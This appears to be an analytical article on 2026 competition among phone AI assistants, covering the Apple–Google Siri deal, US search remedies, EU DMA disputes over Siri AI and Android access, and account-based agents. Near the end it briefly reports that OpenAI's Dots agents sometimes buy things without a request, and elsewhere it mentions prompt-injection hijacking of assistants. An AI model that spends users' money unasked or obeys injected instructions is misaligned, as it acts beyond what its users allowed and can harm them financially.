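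Within hours, Elon Musk called the deal "an unreasonable concentration of power for Google", since it also owns Android and Chrome. Musk runs xAI, whose chatbot Grok competes with Gemini. In August 2025, he had claimed that Apple prevented every AI company except OpenAI from reaching first place in the App Store. But the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached first place that January, according to PPC Land's timeline.

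Musk has an interest in the matter, but he may still be right. iOS had about 28% of the world's smartphone market in 2024, according to PPC Land, and Android has nearly all the rest. If Apple and most Android phone makers rely on Google's models, Google helps power the built-in assistants on most phones outside China. Rival labs now have fewer chances to supply one.

But Google's power over Siri is limited. The deal is reportedly not exclusive, Apple trains models under its own name, and Apple decides what Siri can see and do. Google can't put an ad in Siri's answer or send the user to the Gemini app. Google could hurt Apple by raising its price or withholding its next model, but Apple could switch to another supplier with some difficulty.

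I think Musk's charge is weak for the iPhone and stronger for Android, where Google controls the model and most of what an assistant needs to use it. Google had that power before it made any deal with Apple.

### What happened to ChatGPT's place in Siri

Before iOS 27, ChatGPT was the only outside chatbot built into Apple's software. When Siri couldn't answer a general question, it could offer to pass the question to ChatGPT, and users could also choose ChatGPT for writing help and image generation. This gave OpenAI access to people who had never installed its app.

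Siri AI can answer many of those questions itself. Mendes (2026) reports in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* that, in the June beta, the new app used Siri by default but let users switch to ChatGPT at any time. ChatGPT, which had previously assisted Siri, became an alternative that users had to select.

Viticci predicted in July that Siri's new chatbot abilities would be a serious threat to OpenAI, because most ChatGPT users don't pay for it. Siri AI is also free and already on the phone. People who pay for ChatGPT often want help with coding or long research tasks, which Siri doesn't do well.

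This forecast is plausible but unproven. Siri AI needs a recent device and began as an English-only beta, so most ChatGPT users could not have switched to it in September. The clearest test would be whether people with supported iPhones use ChatGPT less than people with slightly older ones.

OpenAI reportedly chose to concentrate on devices. If they succeed, the company would no longer depend on Apple to reach users. But they would have to be good enough for people to carry a second device or replace their phone, which would be difficult, judging by Bruegel's argument.

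### Whether users can choose another model

Apple could open its software to other companies' models in three ways, which reports often fail to distinguish. It could let developers use those models in their own apps, let users choose a model for tasks such as writing and image generation, or let users replace Siri.

Apple announced the first in June. Bloomberg's *Apple to Let Users Choose Rival AI Models Across iOS 27 Features* (2026) covered the second in May, reporting that Apple planned to offer a choice of outside services in iOS 27 and was working on something similar for Siri. Shortly before the June conference, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) described the expected feature, called Extensions. Any AI company could take part by adding support for it, so an iPhone owner might choose Google's Gemini inside software that already used models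 trained with Gemini's help.

Apple then left the feature out of its announcement. In *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance*, Pritchard (2026) called this a very important omission and asked what had happened to the feature.

On the day iOS 27 came out, AppleInsider's *Siri AI is built to be replaceable by Claude or ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the latest betas contained substantial code to let users replace Siri AI with an alternative. This is good evidence that Apple prepared to offer a choice, but not that it has offered one, because code can sit unused for years. It is unclear whether Apple has since turned the feature on.

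If users can replace Siri with another assistant, the effect on competition depends largely on what data the replacement can reach. For example, a user might switch to Claude and ask about a restaurant that a friend mentioned in a message. If Claude can search the Spotlight index, the user gets the same personal context with a different model. If Apple passes on only the words of the question, Claude can't find the message, and the user loses the main advantage of Siri AI. Letting users choose a model on those terms would do little for competition in personal context.

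### The American search ruling

In August 2024, US District Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads beside search results. One reason was that Google's exclusive agreements with companies such as Apple sent it so many searches that its rivals never got the scale they needed to improve. PPC Land reports that Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 for default positions on phones and browsers.

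In his September 2025 remedies decision, Mehta let Google keep Chrome and keep paying Apple to be the default search engine. But Google had to end exclusive distribution agreements and share some of its search data with competitors, for six years. Mehta admitted that the case required the court to "gaze into a crystal ball", because AI was changing the market quickly.

The ban on exclusive deals also covers the Gemini app. Google may pay Apple to offer the app on iPhones, but not to keep ChatGPT or Claude off them. A later order limited default agreements to one year so that rivals could regularly compete to be the default. Google and the US government appealed in early 2026.

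These rules probably don't apply to the Siri deal, since Google is supplying technology for Apple's product rather than putting its own app in front of users. In search, the court worried most that every query sent to Google helped it improve its results and extend its lead. But Google would learn nothing from Siri requests if Private Cloud Compute works as Apple describes.

The ruling could still affect competition among assistants indirectly. If Google had to stop paying for placement in Safari, Apple would lose more than $20 billion a year and have a stronger reason to get people to ask Siri their questions.

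### Why European iPhones don't have Siri AI

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules for very large technology companies, which it calls gatekeepers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free and effective access to the operating system features that its own services use. The rule covers iOS and iPadOS. If Siri can read the screen and send messages on an iPhone in France, Apple must let ChatGPT do the same if the user agrees.

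Apple responded by keeping Siri AI off iPhones and iPads in the EU, a decision it announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) on the day it introduced the product. This also affected the Apple Watch, which needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI to run it. Apple said at the time that Europeans would still get Siri AI on the Mac and the Vision Pro, which the rule doesn't cover.

Apple says the Commission's "extreme interpretation" would force it to let any assistant read messages, make purchases and control other apps without adequate protection. It also says security researchers have shown that attackers could hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos. Apple offered to build an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants could safely use Siri's abilities. It proposed to launch Siri AI first and introduce the intermediary over 18 months, but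 the Commission refused.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied the next day that "absolutely nothing in the DMA" stopped Apple from introducing new products. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) reports his claim that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption during the talks. Regnier said the exemption would deny other AI agents an equal chance with iPhone users, and that Siri AI was "powered by Google". The Commission therefore saw that a head start for Siri could also benefit Google, which it was already regulating.

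Prompt injection becomes more dangerous when many companies, some of them careless, make assistants with broad permissions. But Siri faces the same attacks, so the risk doesn't justify reserving these abilities for Apple. An 18-month lead would also give Apple a large advantage, because people used to one assistant may not bother to try another.

Some European writers doubted that the DMA was the real reason. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) called it a pretext, arguing that Apple could have left out a few features and that Siri AI was unfinished and did not yet support German. Apple did lose less by leaving Europe out because Siri AI supported so few languages, but that doesn't fully explain the decision, since Apple had planned to offer the same English-language product on Macs there.

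The two sides have since softened their tone. In July, iClarified's *Apple CEO Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU* (2026) reported that Cook had met Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief. In early October, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman still thought Europeans would have to wait at least about five more months, according to van Genabith's *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (2026). A week later, Apple added a sentence to its small print saying it was working constructively with the EU on a way forward, according to Schwuchow's *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU* (2026).

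As of early November, Siri AI was still unavailable on European iPhones. mobiFlip guessed that it would arrive in spring 2027 with iOS 27.5. It cited a German journalist who had heard at an Apple event that the outlook was better than the small print suggested. Apple has not given a date.

### What Google has to open on Android

The Commission used the same article of the DMA against Google. On 16 July 2026 it adopted a decision requiring Google to open 11 Android features to rival assistants, free of charge, on its own and other manufacturers' phones. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have Android devices.

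The features follow the steps in handling a request. An assistant has to process the user's speech, interpret the situation, and act, and it needs enough computing power to do all this quickly.

| Stage | Feature | Google may require certification |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | Long press on the home button | No |
| | Wake word, like "Hey Google" | No |
| Understanding the context | Data that apps store on the phone | Yes |
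| | Suggestions based on what the user is doing | Yes |
| | Live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Acting | Tasks that apps make available, such as sending a message | Yes |
| | Operating an app's screen on the user's behalf | Yes |
| | Changing the phone's settings | Yes |
| Computing resources | Google's on-device models | No |
| | Running the assistant's own models on the phone | No |
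| | Working in the background | No |

Suppose someone in Madrid wants to use ChatGPT on an Android phone for the restaurant question. Under the decision, they could wake it by voice while cooking. If the messaging app and the user allowed it, ChatGPT could find the friend's message on the phone. It could then open a booking app in a hidden window, choose a table and fill in the details while the user did something else. Google calls this last ability Computer Control and currently reserves it for its own services.

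Google has until 1 August 2027 to provide most of this. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

The decision gives rival assistants more access to the phone than to the data on Google's servers. It requires Google to let them work with Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone through Android. That list leaves out Google Photos and the user's Search history, both of which Personal Intelligence uses. A rival could therefore match Gemini at sending a message and still have less information about what the user likes.

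According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), a second decision on the same day requires Google to share anonymised search data with competing search engines from January 2027, and providers of AI chatbots that offer search can also apply for it. A company like OpenAI could use that data to improve its answers about public facts such as opening hours.

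#### The dispute over certification

Five of the 11 features need the user's consent and can also require a certificate. These are all three features for acting and two of the three for understanding context. Google can require an assistant to meet privacy and security standards before it uses these features, but can't add commercial conditions. Google has to publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and accept applications from 1 May, and each assessment may take no more than four weeks. An assistant submitted on 1 May could have its certificate by the end of the month.

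Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, argues that certification gives Google back some of the control the Commission meant to take away. The features that require certification are the ones a rival assistant needs most. Google or a body it approves will judge competitors by vague standards, such as whether an assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Google may also suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious harm to users.

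The analysis contrasts this with an earlier decision about opening iOS, in which the Commission told Apple that a gatekeeper could not choose who benefited from access. According to the analysis, the most likely explanation is that the Commission now sees AI agents as riskier than the connected devices in the Apple case.

If so, Apple may get a similar arrangement. The Commission rejected Apple's Trusted System Agent plan in June, then accepted security checks for Google's rivals in July. Regnier's main public objection to Apple's plan was the 18-month wait, so the Commission might accept a version with certification and a shorter delay. That would fit the friendlier tone in October, but neither side has described such a compromise.

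Apple could also complain about the timing. Gemini can keep its special access on Android while rivals wait until August 2027, more than a year after the decision. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI under similar conditions and could not. Google's features were already in use, so the Commission could only set a date for opening them, whereas it could insist that Siri AI give rivals equal access from the first day.

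#### Google's objections

Google makes much the same security argument as Apple. In *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, it says assistants already have safe access to Android, with phone makers helping to vet them, and that the decision gives outside apps powerful permissions without that protection. It also says the search decision would expose people's private searches to unfamiliar companies without adequate anonymisation.

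The certification scheme partly addresses the first objection, because Google can keep unsafe assistants from using the most powerful features. The second objection is harder to judge from outside. The Commission says it developed the anonymisation method with privacy experts and may revise it later, but search histories, like saved chats, can identify a person even without a name.

In September, Google challenged both decisions in court (Sood, 2026, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*). An appeal does not by itself suspend a Commission decision, so the deadlines still apply unless a court orders otherwise.

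The decisions don't cover the Apple deal or require Google to offer Personal Intelligence in Europe, where Google has withheld it without giving a reason. For now, Europeans with either kind of phone lack the features the January commentators compared.

### Agents that work through accounts

While regulators were deciding who could use a phone's features, other companies built agents that depend less on those features and work through online accounts instead. The user signs in to services such as email, a calendar or a shop and gives the agent permission to use them. The agent runs on its maker's servers and connects to those services directly, so it needs no special access to the phone and can keep working when the phone is off.

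OpenAI launched agents of this kind, called Dots, in September 2026 for its more expensive subscriptions. On 2 December it extended them to people who pay $20 a month, as Fortune reported. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through a user's connected accounts, sometimes without a request.

Meta has a rival personal agent called Muse. Mark Zuckerberg said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in about six weeks, according to the broadcaster CNA. The number of regular users may be much lower, but the figure still shows that a company without a phone operating system can quickly find a large audience for a personal agent. Meta could do this partly because it already reaches people through apps such as Instagram and WhatsApp.

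Google competes here too, with Gemini Tasks. Apple has been more cautious. When reporters asked Craig Federighi about agents in June, he said it was "very early days" for helpful long tasks but that everyone was building on similar foundations, Axios reported. Ray Wang, an analyst at Constellation Research, thought consumers would forgive Apple for taking longer if it protected their privacy, but he expected software developers to be less patient.

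These agents widen the competition beyond Gemini and Siri. OpenAI and Meta can get personal data from the user's accounts instead of the phone, and act through websites instead of apps. If many people come to rely on these agents, Apple's control of the side button and Google's control of the wake word will matter less.

Google would still have power over them, because much of the data they need is in Gmail and Google Calendar. An OpenAI agent can read a user's Gmail only if Google provides access, and only on Google's terms. Apple's advantage would be narrower but harder to get around. Dots could book the table if a friend had recommended the restaurant by email, but if the friend had texted the name to an iPhone, Siri would probably be the only one of these assistants able to read it.
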